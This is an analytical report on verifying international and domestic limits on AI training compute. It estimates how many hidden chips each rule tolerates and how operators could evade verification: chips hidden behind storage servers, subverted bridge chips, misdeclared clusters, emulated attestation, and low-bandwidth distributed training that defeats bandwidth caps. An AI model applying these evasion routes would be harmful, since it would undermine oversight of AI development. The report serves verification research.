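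The limit does little to enforce the lower threshold, because the same 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days without ever being in a monitored facility. Chip counts alone therefore can't rule out an unapproved run of this size, and the coalition would have to rely on other evidence.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares the limits in the Scher agreement with those in three other proposals from 2025. It lists another ban in that agreement, on post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP, which is equivalent to 32 chips for 90 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require licensing from 10^25.

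Miotti and Aguirre would also limit processing speed. Miotti's maximum is 10^19 FLOP/s, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and Aguirre's is 10^20 FLOP/s, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. Licensing would begin at 100 H100-equivalents under Miotti's proposal and 1,000 under Aguirre's.

A speed limit can partly replace a limit on total computation. At 40% of peak, a cluster with Miotti's maximum speed would take almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a verifier that was sure no cluster exceeded the limit would have little need to check the total as well. A cluster with Aguirre's maximum speed would take less than ten months, so the verifier would still have to monitor how long runs lasted.

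All four proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* need an upper bound on cluster size, but only two include ways to look for chips outside the system. Scher's and Miotti's include satellite surveillance and monitoring of power consumption. Al Ramiah's and Aguirre's include measures to control known chips and track new ones, but none to detect hidden capacity. Tracking every new chip could eventually provide much of the upper bound, but it wouldn't account for chips that were already missing when the agreement began.

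### How many hidden chips each rule can tolerate

The table converts the limits into H100-equivalents. For limits in FLOP, it assumes a 90-day run at 40% of peak. One column gives the number of hidden chips that would reach the limit on their own, and the next gives the number needed if declared chips already account for 90% of it. Figures are rounded.

| Rule | Quantity limited | Upper bound needed? | Hidden chips alone | Hidden chips if 90% is declared | Evidence |
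|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to run the advertised model | None | No | No number matters | No number matters | Attestation, where the provider offers it |
| US remote-access rule | 12 million TPP for covered companies | Yes, on the computing power they receive | 750 | 75 | Customer and ownership records |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP per model | Yes, or a full training record | 3,200 | 320 | Developer's notification, backed by fines |
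| California and New York laws | 10^26 FLOP per model | Yes, or a full training record | 32,000 | 3,200 | Developer's own reporting, backed by penalties |
| Scher agreement: training ban | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | 320 | 32 | Not in force; proposes inspectors, chip tracking and intelligence |
| Scher agreement: unmonitored clusters | 16 H100-equivalents | Yes | 17 | 2 or 3 | As above |
| Al Ramiah proposal: training ban | 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 3,200 | 320 | Not in force; proposes inspectors and production tracking |
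| Miotti proposal: training ban | 10^27 FLOP | Yes | 320,000 | 32,000 | Not in force; proposes inspectors, a chip registry and surveillance |
| Miotti proposal: speed limit | 10^19 FLOP/s | Yes | 10,000 | 1,000 | As above |
| Aguirre proposal: training ban | 10^27 FLOP | Yes | 320,000 | 32,000 | Not in force; proposes a chip registry and proofs of training |
| Aguirre proposal: speed limit | 10^20 FLOP/s | Yes | 100,000 | 10,000 | As above |

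The numbers vary so widely that a method good enough for one rule could be useless for another. Evidence that limits hidden chips to 1,000 would help to enforce the California and New York thresholds unless the declared run was already within about 3% of them. The same evidence couldn't rule out a secret run above 10^24 FLOP, which needs less than a third of that many chips.

The US remote-access rule permits more computation than its low chip count suggests, because it limits speed but not the total. At 40% of peak, 750 H100s can do 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year. A company just below the US threshold could therefore break the training ban in the Scher agreement within 90 days and come close to the EU threshold within a year.

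An operator could also split a prohibited run between undisclosed chips and declared chips whose work it misreports, keeping each part too small to attract attention. Baker and colleagues suggest countering this with a safety margin. For example, the verifier could look for violations half as large as the one it wants to rule out, among both the declared and the hidden chips.

### Are penalties and whistleblowers enough?

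Domestic laws may not need a technical upper bound. A training run above 10^26 FLOP is hard to keep secret within a company. A 90-day run takes 32,000 H100s, which cost about $1 billion at the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues (about $500,000 for 16). The developer has to buy or rent the chips, pay for electricity and employ people to run them. Courts can order it to hand over the records, and employees can report it. The developer also has little to gain from hiding the run, since it can legally train the model if it meets the reporting and safety duties.

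The main objection is that the penalties can be small compared with the cost of a large run. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.1% of that $1 billion. The penalty may be enough when compliance means publishing documents and reporting incidents, but it would deter much less if the law prohibited the model or delayed its release for a year. The EU's fines grow with a company's turnover, so they deter large developers more.

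Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but describe their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If each person who knows about some hidden chips independently has a 1% chance of reporting them, the chance that at least one of 100 people reports is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With only 10 people, it is just under 10%. Whistleblowers are therefore probably least reliable where the tolerances are tightest, because a company that needs 75 more chips is likely to have to tell fewer people than one that needs 32,000.

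The case for a technical bound is stronger between rival states. A government that wants to break an agreement controls the police and courts that would otherwise enforce it, and can punish people who talk. If fear cuts each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, it takes 100 people who know to give the same 10% chance of discovery that 10 gave before. The other side also has more to lose. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't trust their rivals to do the same, because limiting only their own could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

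An agreement might fail even if both sides comply. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They want coalition members to search for existing chips as well as track new ones, because voluntary declarations would not remove that suspicion. They think old chips will matter even if they soon make up a negligible share of the world's supply, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A 90-day run on 320 chips can exceed 10^24 FLOP.

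However, states may have to start with the same kinds of evidence as domestic regulators. According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work need relatively little preparation, while an operator could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. They add that a verifier without an exact bound could respond to unclear evidence by asking for an explanation, investigating one site more closely, demanding more intrusive checks or, in an extreme case, asking the other side to switch off some clusters until the investigation ends.

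The amount of evidence needed depends partly on how large a violation has to be to matter. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to uses of thousands of advanced chips over several months. They warn that verification below that scale might have to intrude on smaller clusters and even consumer hardware, and that small violations might be indistinguishable from statistical noise. A secret run on 320 chips would break the central ban in the Scher agreement, but it falls below the range Baker and colleagues analyze.

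The relevant size is also likely to shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, the 320 chips needed today would fall to about 107 after one year, 36 after two and 12 after three, which is fewer than the 16 that anyone could legally keep without monitoring. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't prevent a particular capability forever, but could give governments time to prepare defenses. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last for decades if necessary, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms.

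## What kinds of device can an attestation report miss?

A few hundred undisclosed accelerators could be old chips in a side room, chips in a rack labeled as storage, or a cluster the operator has declared as a separate project. A verifier with only attestation reports would miss all of them, but each leaves different evidence outside the reports.

### What each component can report

Hosts, network cards and switches can work without the full layout of a cluster, so they don't have it. A switch, for example, delivers data by passing it to the next device. O'Gara and colleagues think this makes it hard to limit cluster size through chips or switches alone.

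Suppose one port of a switch leads to a machine that the operator calls a storage server. The switch has the machine's network address, but the address doesn't show whether the machine contains disks or eight accelerators, because either would be connected inside the machine, behind its network card.

The verifier could try to combine the neighbor lists of all attested components into one map, but the map would extend only as far as the last attested device on each path. It would show an inspector which cables lead to unattested equipment, but not what that equipment is or what lies behind it. The operator's management software could fill in more of the map, but the operator could tamper with that software, and O'Gara and colleagues add that it may differ between data centers.

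The table compares what a full set of valid reports shows with what may be true. A bridge is a device that passes data between governed accelerators and undisclosed ones.

| Omission | What the reports show | What is true | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators without the mechanism | All governed accelerators are genuine | Older, foreign or consumer chips also take part | Purchase and import records, inspection, electricity use |
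| Accelerators behind a host or a "storage" machine | A governed accelerator and its host run approved software | The host exchanges training data with other accelerators | Opening the machine, its electricity use, its traffic, a review of the host's software |
| Governed chip used as a bridge | The chip is genuine and in its expected state | Someone has subverted it to pass data to undisclosed chips | Signs of tampering, unexplained cables or traffic |
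| Second cluster declared as separate | Two clusters, each with a correct list of chips | Both clusters train the same model | Traffic between them, matching model snapshots, staff interviews |
| Invented accelerator | One more accelerator than the site has | No such chip is there | Physical count, simultaneous computing tests, manufacturer's records |
| Device that stands in for another | A harmless machine, or a chip at its registered site | The machine is an accelerator, or the chip is working elsewhere | Opening the machine, checking serial numbers, timing replies |

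### Accelerators without the mechanism

NVIDIA's attestation service began with the H100, so older chips may be unable to use it. According to Alpay and Alpay, NVIDIA's hardware attestation also requires data-center parts and doesn't cover an ordinary tenant on a consumer card, even one from the recent Blackwell generation.

Consumer cards are a realistic source of extra computing power. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and connected them for AI training, in breach of NVIDIA's terms of service. They also cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centers.

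A foreign chip may be able to attest but still be ungoverned, because the verifier has to trust the manufacturer that certifies the chip's key. Gloria Z thinks an international treaty probably couldn't rely only on manufacturers headquartered in one country. Each additional manufacturer would need its own mechanism that both sides accept. O'Gara and colleagues expect the number of manufacturers to grow as companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design their own chips.

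The stock of chips without a mechanism also grows as long as factories keep making them. O'Gara and colleagues therefore prefer methods that work on existing hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest network taps and power sensors, which verifiers could add to chips that have no secure features. This would let verifiers monitor an ungoverned chip, but they have to find it first.

To avoid monitoring ordinary users, O'Gara and colleagues suggest exempting gaming GPUs and other chips not designed for large-scale training. That seems sensible while such chips are a poor substitute for data-center accelerators, but a verifier who needs an upper bound on cluster size would still have to estimate how many exempt chips an operator could use. O'Gara and colleagues accept that the exemptions would need regular review as cheaper hardware improves.

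### Accelerators behind another machine

Gloria Z gives an example in which an attested machine does only a small part of the work. A user runs a software assistant inside a protected area of a rented server and confirms through attestation that the server is running the right program. However, the assistant gets its answers from a language model on another company's computers. The report on the assistant is accurate, but it doesn't cover the machines that do most of the computation.

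A training cluster can have the same gap. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a system whose protected area consists of one virtual machine and the GPUs assigned to it. Encryption stops outsiders from reading data on the links between them, but the software inside can still send results through the server's network card to a machine outside the protected area.

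O'Gara and colleagues describe a way around limits on direct connections between accelerators. Data would leave one accelerator over PCIe and pass through the host CPU to others. This would probably slow training, and designers could discourage it by adding a delay to PCIe connections. They couldn't close the route altogether, because hosts also use it to fetch training data and save copies of the model.

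A machine that the operator declares as storage or data loading is a convenient place to hide accelerators, because its declared use would explain regular traffic with the governed servers. The verifier would have to judge whether the amount and timing of the traffic fit that use.

The attestation report contains a fingerprint of the program on the host, so a verifier with the source code could also check where that program sends data. However, the fingerprint has to cover every setting that matters. Gloria Z reports that a security audit of WhatsApp's protected AI service found many vulnerabilities in settings that the fingerprint left out. If a fingerprint left out the list of permitted destinations, an honest host and a dishonest one could produce the same fingerprint.

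### Bridges and clusters that are not really separate

A few bridges may be enough to join two clusters because of the way large training runs divide their work. In data parallelism, each cluster keeps a copy of the model and processes different training examples. It then calculates a gradient, which is a list of the changes that would improve the model on those examples. If the first cluster's average gradient over n₁ examples is g₁, and the second's over n₂ examples is g₂, the combined gradient is

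g = (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂) / (n₁ + n₂).

Both clusters apply g to their copies and continue. Thousands of accelerators on each side help calculate g₁ and g₂, but only these averages have to cross between the clusters. The number of bridges depends mainly on how much data they must carry, and the other chips can work normally.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that this could make cheating much easier. An operator might need to subvert only the few devices that carry the averages to evade a limit on connections, whereas under a licensing scheme it might have to defeat the mechanism on every chip it wanted to use without permission. If the operator changes something that such a device doesn't measure, the device's attestation report still matches the manufacturer's reference values.

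An operator can also misstate the boundary between clusters without hiding any chips. Suppose it declares two clusters of 2,000 accelerators, each training its own model. Over 90 days at 40% of peak, each cluster does about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If they are really training one model together, the total is 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP, and a verifier that accepts the declared boundary will underestimate the size of the run even if it counts all 4,000 chips correctly.

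Some proposals would give users more reason to make this kind of misstatement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that users who can show their chips are in small clusters, with little bandwidth to the outside, might not have to explain in detail what they do with them. The exemption is safe only if the verifier can check the bandwidth as well as the number of chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes an interlock, a component on the accelerator's data path, that would cryptographically authenticate transfers between machines.

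Better methods for training across distant sites would make cluster boundaries harder to establish. O'Gara and colleagues expect such methods to weaken cluster size limits and workload checks the most. The methods would weaken location checks and licenses less because these apply to each chip separately.

The verifier could look for undisclosed accelerators by comparing the work in a declared run with what the declared chips could have done, but the comparison is imprecise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that training software often repeats calculations to save memory, so chips might do 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a run that the operator declares as 10^25 FLOP. That 50% difference is about seven times the contribution of the 2,150 undisclosed accelerators at the imaginary site.

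### The two errors that emulation causes

An emulated device presents itself to the verifier as something it is not. It can make the reported number of accelerators too high or too low. Let R be the number in the reports, f the number of those that don't exist, and h the number of real accelerators that the reports leave out. The true number is then

R − f + h.

Invented devices increase f, but they can't make the true number larger than R + h, so a verifier who wants only a maximum can ignore them. They matter when a rule sets a minimum or a share. For example, under the 25% limit in the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, a company with 26,000 of its 100,000 H100-equivalents outside the trusted countries would have broken the rule. Reporting 4,000 invented H100-equivalents inside those countries would have lowered the reported share to exactly 25%.

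The two errors can also cancel out. If 2,150 of the imaginary site's 30,000 reported accelerators don't exist, and 2,150 undisclosed ones do, the total is correct, but about 7% of the real accelerators are running software that nobody has checked.

Tests that make all reported devices compute at the same time can't put an upper bound on hidden capacity, but they can expose a reported device that doesn't exist, unless an undisclosed accelerator answers in its place. The numerical fingerprint that Monfared and colleagues use can identify a GPU's model but not the individual chip, so an undisclosed GPU of the same model would pass.

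Stand-in devices increase h. An accelerator server can respond on the network as if it were a storage server, or another device can answer for a chip that the owner has moved. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who could copy a chip's secret key to a second device could leave that device at the registered site to reply to location checks while using the original chip elsewhere. The verifier would notice the duplicate if both devices used the key to attest, but the owner has no reason to have the original do so.

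Even a genuine report may not come from the machine that the verifier thinks it has reached. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The protocol establishes that the software is intact, but not where the server is. An attacker could let a client check a legitimate server and then divert the client's data to a different machine. The researchers, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

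Physical access makes emulation easier. SecurityWeek and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* report that researchers in 2025 and 2026 found ways to use such access to extract attestation keys or forge reports. They also report that Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside the threats their products are meant to resist. Research designs often exclude physical attacks too. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting to properties of AI models, does not try to prevent someone from physically swapping GPUs. These limits may suit a customer who trusts the data center's guards and cameras, but under a treaty the operator controls the building and may itself be the attacker.

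### How much do enclosures and random checks help?

O'Gara and colleagues discuss several ways to make tampering harder. A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see quickly that someone has opened it. A tamper-respondent enclosure also reacts, for example by deleting a key that the GPU needs to start. It might detect an intrusion with a fine electrical mesh or with radio waves whose reflections change when someone opens the case.

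How well this works depends on the operator. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who will spend heavily but want to avoid discovery from those who don't care about being caught. A seal that shows tampering deters the first group if someone inspects it. Against the second group, an enclosure has to disable the chip or resist the attack.

Enclosures for AI chips are also hard to engineer. Much of the existing research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, but an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, and the heat has to escape. Technicians also have to reach failed parts to replace them. Even rare false alarms become frequent across many servers. If the imaginary site enclosed each of its 3,750 eight-GPU servers, and each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, the site would have about one a day.

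Random inspections are least effective when the operator needs only a few bridges. Suppose eight of the 30,000 governed accelerators are bridges, and inspectors examine 300 accelerators at random with a method that always detects tampering. Their chance of finding at least one bridge is 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%. They would need to examine 7,500 to raise it to 90%. If all eight bridges are in one server and the inspectors choose whole servers at random, they would have to open 90% of the servers to have a 90% chance of finding them. If the operator had to subvert 2,150 chips instead, the first inspection of 300 would almost certainly find at least one.

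Remote tests at random times are cheaper and can reveal that a governed chip is busy with something else. Monfared and colleagues ran puzzles on an NVIDIA T4, an older data-center GPU. The average solution time was 19 seconds on an otherwise idle chip, 33 seconds alongside a small language model and 52 seconds alongside a larger one. A bridge that mostly forwards data might use too little of the chip's computing power to cause such a delay.

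Enclosures and random tests make it riskier to subvert governed chips, but an operator that hides accelerators behind a supposed storage server may not need to subvert any. The verifier must also still try to prove that nobody has tampered with the governed chips. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, the blogger nacicankaya cites research on malicious changes to a chip's materials that are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, and considers cables and buildings easier to inspect than chips.

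## How much can ungoverned accelerators add to a training run?

Accelerators hidden behind a supposed storage server add little to a training run if they spend most of their time waiting for data. O'Gara and colleagues call high-bandwidth communication between accelerators a key requirement for training the most advanced AI systems, so they consider it a good place to verify and limit clusters. Since 2023, however, researchers have found ways to train one model on several groups of chips with much less data exchanged between the groups.

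### What the chips have to exchange

Suppose 1,200 accelerators train a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in two bytes. The model has 80 layers, and each layer passes 10,000 numbers to the next for every token (a word or part of a word). Each training step processes 8 million tokens and takes 10 seconds. An operator could divide this work between two sites in three ways.

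In tensor parallelism, the sites share the arithmetic inside every layer. They combine their partial results about four times per layer in each step, and one set of results takes 8 million × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 160 GB. Over 80 layers, that comes to about 51,000 GB per step, so the link would have to carry 41,000 Gbit/s in each direction. The chips also have to wait for each exchange to finish before starting the next calculation. Operators therefore normally use tensor parallelism only within a server or rack, where the links are fastest.

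In pipeline parallelism, one site runs the first 40 layers and the other runs the last 40. Each step sends only the 160 GB of results at the boundary forward across the link and 160 GB of corrections back, which requires 128 Gbit/s in each direction.

In data parallelism, each site has a copy of the whole model, and the sites average their gradients after every step. A gradient has one number per parameter, so each site sends 200 GB, or 1,600 Gbit, per step. At one step every 10 seconds, each site sends an average of 160 Gbit/s.

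### Merging less often

Google researchers introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) in 2023 to reduce the traffic in data parallelism. All groups start with the same parameters θ. Each group trains alone for H steps, ends up with its own parameters θₘ, and sends the difference. With M groups, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ).

A second optimizer applies Δ to θ, adding momentum from earlier merges, and the groups start again from the result. If each merge involves D gigabits and a step lasts t seconds, the average bandwidth is

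B = D / (H × t).

For the 100-billion-parameter model, merging every 500 steps requires 1,600 / (500 × 10) = 0.32 Gbit/s, instead of 160.

An average of 0.32 Gbit/s is too low for groups that stop training while they merge. The transfer would take 5,000 seconds, as long as the training between merges, so the chips would be idle half the time. A link ten times as fast would reduce the idle time to 9%.

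Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to avoid this. They merged different fragments of the model at different times, let the groups continue training while a fragment was in transit, and sent 4-bit numbers. They simulated a 100-billion-parameter model with 4.9-second steps and merges every 100 steps. Ordinary data parallelism needed 391 Gbit/s of bandwidth to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, the original DiLoCo needed 49, and the version with all three changes needed 1.1.

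How far an operator can compress the data depends on the method. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), also from Google, reports that 4-bit numbers raised a small model's loss by only 0.09%, but 2-bit numbers raised it by 32%. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text.) Douillard and colleagues also found that setting some values to zero was significantly worse than using fewer bits.

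In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a large model with a method that sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values and treats the rest as zero. Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 for its position. The method adds what it leaves out to later merges. It sends an average of 0.22 bits per parameter, about 146 times fewer than sending every value in 32 bits.

The table applies these methods to the model with 10-second steps. The bandwidth is the average in each direction between two groups.

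| Data format | Data per merge | Steps between merges | Average bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, ordinary data parallelism | 200 GB | 1 | 160 Gbit/s |
| 16-bit | 200 GB | 100 | 1.6 Gbit/s |
| 16-bit | 200 GB | 500 | 0.32 Gbit/s |
| 4-bit | 50 GB | 100 | 0.4 Gbit/s |
| 4-bit | 50 GB | 500 | 0.08 Gbit/s |
| Lidin and colleagues' compression | 2.7 GB | 30 | 0.07 Gbit/s |

The hypothetical site with 30,000 accelerators would probably train a larger model. If that model had a trillion parameters and trained on 20 million tokens per step, each step would also take about 10 seconds, but every bandwidth in the table would be ten times as high. Traffic on each link also grows with the number of groups. If n groups pass the data around a ring, each link carries 2(n − 1)/n times as much as with two groups, or 1.75 times as much for eight.

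### Rules that limit bandwidth

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements and lists restrictions on bandwidth or latency (the delay before data arrives) in five of them. Such restrictions work well against ordinary data parallelism. With a limit of 1 Gbit/s, two groups training the 100-billion-parameter model would take 1,600 seconds to exchange the gradients from a 10-second step, so their chips would be idle more than 99% of the time.

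The same limit has little effect if the groups merge less often. They could still merge as often as every 160 steps with 16-bit numbers, every 40 steps with 4-bit numbers, or every 3 steps with the compression in *Covenant-72B*. To prevent 4-bit merges every 500 steps, the limit would have to be below 0.08 Gbit/s, which is slower than many home internet connections. Even 0.08 Gbit/s would allow merges every 28 steps with the compression in *Covenant-72B*, which used merges every 30 steps.

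Adding delays, such as through the slower PCIe connections that O'Gara and colleagues suggested, is even less effective. The delays would badly disrupt tensor parallelism, but Douillard and colleagues found that loss rose by less than 0.2% when merged updates arrived up to 10 steps late, which is 100 seconds if each step takes 10 seconds.

The host is also a convenient place to merge updates. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the program that merges them runs entirely on ordinary CPUs, and each group of accelerators copies its model to its hosts' memory after every step. A governed accelerator therefore never has to connect directly to a hidden one.

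A bandwidth limit can still set a minimum size for each hidden group. If a group can't share layers with another site, it has to store the whole model itself. Douillard and colleagues put the memory for a 100-billion-parameter model and its main training data structures at 1,117 GB. That would require at least 14 H100s with 80 GB each, and a trillion-parameter model would need about 140. The operator could use fewer chips by choosing smaller number formats or using the hosts' memory, but this would probably slow training. Bandwidth limits may therefore be more useful alongside a cap on group size, as in designs that put chips in pods with limited external bandwidth.

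### Results from distributed training runs

The first experiments were small. According to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026), the original DiLoCo work trained models with 60 to 400 million parameters on up to eight A100s, the NVIDIA data-center GPUs that preceded the H100. A later project, Photon, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters at up to five sites on different continents, but each site had no more than two H100s.

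Douillard and colleagues compared their method with ordinary data parallelism on models with up to 4 billion parameters. In one test, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, using two groups that merged every 100 steps. Both methods reached a loss of 2.45, but data parallelism exchanged 4,418 TB and their method only 11 TB. They estimated that over a 1 Gbit/s link, the run would take 1,097 hours with data parallelism and less than 9 hours with their method.

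The Decoupled DiLoCo team used eight groups, each merging one of the model's 24 fragments at every step, and compared models of up to 9 billion parameters with ordinary runs. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, with 2 to 5 Gbit/s of bandwidth between sites according to the project's blog post, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). Training ran about as fast as it did with the same method in one data center. Data parallelism was more than 10 to 20 times slower over the same links, but the team calls this comparison somewhat contrived because nobody had reserved more bandwidth for it.

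The model in *Covenant-72B* is much larger, with 72 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues let anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200s join the run over the internet. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), up to 20 such participants worked at once. They exchanged compressed updates through a commercial cloud storage service rather than connecting to each other directly.

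| Run | Model size | Groups | Merges and connection | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo, Douillard and colleagues | 4 billion | 2 | Every 100 steps, 4-bit | Loss of 2.26, against 2.25 for an ordinary run |
| Decoupled DiLoCo team | 9 billion | 8 | Every 24 steps | Text tests 68.0, against 67.8; image tests 55.3, against 56.2 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo team | 12 billion | 8, in four US regions | 2–5 Gbit/s | About the same speed as in one data center |
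| INTELLECT-1, as Lidin and colleagues report | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers with 112 H100s | Internet | No matched ordinary run; 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
| *Covenant-72B*, Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | Up to 20 | Internet, every 30 steps | 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.5% and 65.6% for two centrally trained models of similar size |

The comparisons for *Covenant-72B* are the least reliable because the models had different training data and methods, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled. The two centrally trained models did better on some other benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, which tests common sense.

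Distributed training doesn't always work this well. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that other developers trained over the internet, scored 24.2% on MMLU in the same evaluation, about the score expected from guessing among four answers. Decoupled DiLoCo also cites Acker and colleagues (2025), whose variant of DiLoCo produced worse models than data parallelism.

The controlled comparisons are also far smaller than the runs that most of the laws and proposals cover. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the Decoupled DiLoCo team's test of a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/3,000 of 10^26. The penalty may shrink at larger scales. In Douillard and colleagues' tests with merges every 100 steps, the gap in loss fell from 1.4% with 35 million parameters to 0.4% with 4 billion. The Decoupled DiLoCo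 team also say that their results improve predictably with scale, as in Charles and colleagues' *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025).

The *Covenant-72B* run was already large enough to matter for the strictest proposals. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the Scher agreement's training ban would begin. An operator could break that ban in 90 days by combining 21 clusters, each small enough to avoid monitoring. The *Covenant-72B* run combined up to 20 groups that were only slightly larger.

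Developers also have legitimate reasons to adopt these methods, so using them is not evidence of cheating. Decoupled DiLoCo simulated 150,000 chips that each failed about once a year. Dividing the chips into eight groups raised the share of time spent on useful training from 88% to 98%, because a failure interrupted only one group.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. One pool of chips can write the answers while another updates the model. The second pool sends the updated weights (the model's parameters) to the first, and the first sends back text. The chips writing answers don't have to exchange gradients with other chips.

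INTELLECT-2 (2025), from the company Prime Intellect, split the work between volunteers around the world, who used their own GPUs to generate answers, and a central group of chips, which updated a 32-billion-parameter model. The central group accepted answers from slightly older versions of the model, so it could continue training without waiting for answers from the newest one.

Suppose the imaginary site uses its 2,150 undisclosed accelerators to write answers with the 100-billion-parameter model. Sending them new weights every 30 minutes takes 0.9 Gbit/s. If each accelerator writes 1,000 tokens per second and each token is 4 bytes, sending the text back takes only 0.07 Gbit/s. Compressing the changes in the weights, or sending them less often, would reduce the bandwidth needed for the weights.

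Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on every answer, writing the answers accounts for 25% of the computation. If the model writes four answers for each one used in training, writing accounts for 57%. The 2,150 undisclosed accelerators make up less than 7% of the combined total, so writing answers would provide enough work to keep them all busy.

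The same accelerators could contribute even without a network connection. Over 90 days, they could write 17 trillion tokens of training text for another model, which would take up about 67 TB. An employee could carry that into the declared data center on a few hard drives, so limiting network bandwidth would not prevent it. However, old answers become less useful for reinforcement learning as the model changes, so this method would be better suited to producing ordinary training data.

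### What pooling costs

If all groups have to finish before a merge, the slowest one delays the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo tested this with four groups on one type of Google TPU accelerator and four on another. The slowest group was 18% behind the fastest, and the test added another 10% of variation in speed. When every merge waited for all eight groups, the system did useful work only 84% of the time. If the imaginary site's 30,000 governed accelerators lost 16% of their time this way, the site would lose the computing power of 4,800 accelerators, more than twice what the hidden ones could add.

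The team avoided most of this loss by waiting briefly before each merge, then leaving out any groups that were still behind. This kept all the groups working all the time, and the model did about as well as before. Without the short wait, the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because most merges included only one group. An operator therefore needs well-tuned software to make good use of slower chips.

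Differences in number formats can also make older chips less useful. An A100 does 16-bit arithmetic at about a third of an H100's speed. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which an A100 doesn't support. If the governed H100s train with 8-bit numbers, a hidden A100 adds only about a sixth as much computing power as one of them. The two groups of chips can still merge their results if they convert them to a shared format.

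Chips from another manufacturer would also need their own version of the training software. Periodic merging makes this easier than ordinary data parallelism does, because each group of chips can prepare and run its program independently. But both types of chip in the Decoupled DiLoCo test came from Google, so the results don't show how much work it would take to combine NVIDIA chips with Chinese ones, for example.

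Efficiency can fall as the number of groups increases. When Douillard and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens with four groups instead of two, its loss rose from 2.45 to 2.47. In the ordinary run, loss fell from 2.52 to 2.45 as training increased from 100 billion to 250 billion tokens. By interpolation, an ordinary run would reach 2.47 at about 190 billion tokens, so the four-group run did as well as an ordinary run on about 77% as many tokens. Some of this drop in efficiency may come from processing more tokens per step, which also made the run about twice as fast. The Decoupled DiLoCo team found little difference between two and eight groups, but slightly worse results with 16 on a small model.

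*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) explains that unreliable connections can also make training unstable, because failed merges can let the groups' models drift too far apart. It proposes approximate merges that tolerate delays and failures better. In tests over slow connections, on models with up to about a billion parameters, training progress was comparable to DiLoCo's or closely matched it, and the chips spent much less time waiting.

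### Effective added compute

Suppose an operator has N governed accelerators and adds U hidden ones. Let e be the work that each hidden accelerator does, compared with a governed one, after allowing for its lower speed and any waiting. Let q be the share of the combined work that remains useful after the losses from merging. The effective addition, in governed accelerators, is

E = q × (N + e × U) − N.

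If merging causes no losses, q is 1 and E is e × U. Any loss also affects the governed accelerators, and there are many more of those than hidden ones. The table gives E, rounded to the nearest ten, for 30,000 governed and 2,150 hidden accelerators.

| Efficiency of hidden accelerators (e) | No merging loss | 1% merging loss | 5% merging loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,150 | 1,830 | 540 |
| 80% | 1,720 | 1,400 | 130 |
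| 50% | 1,080 | 760 | −480 |
| 25% | 540 | 230 | −990 |

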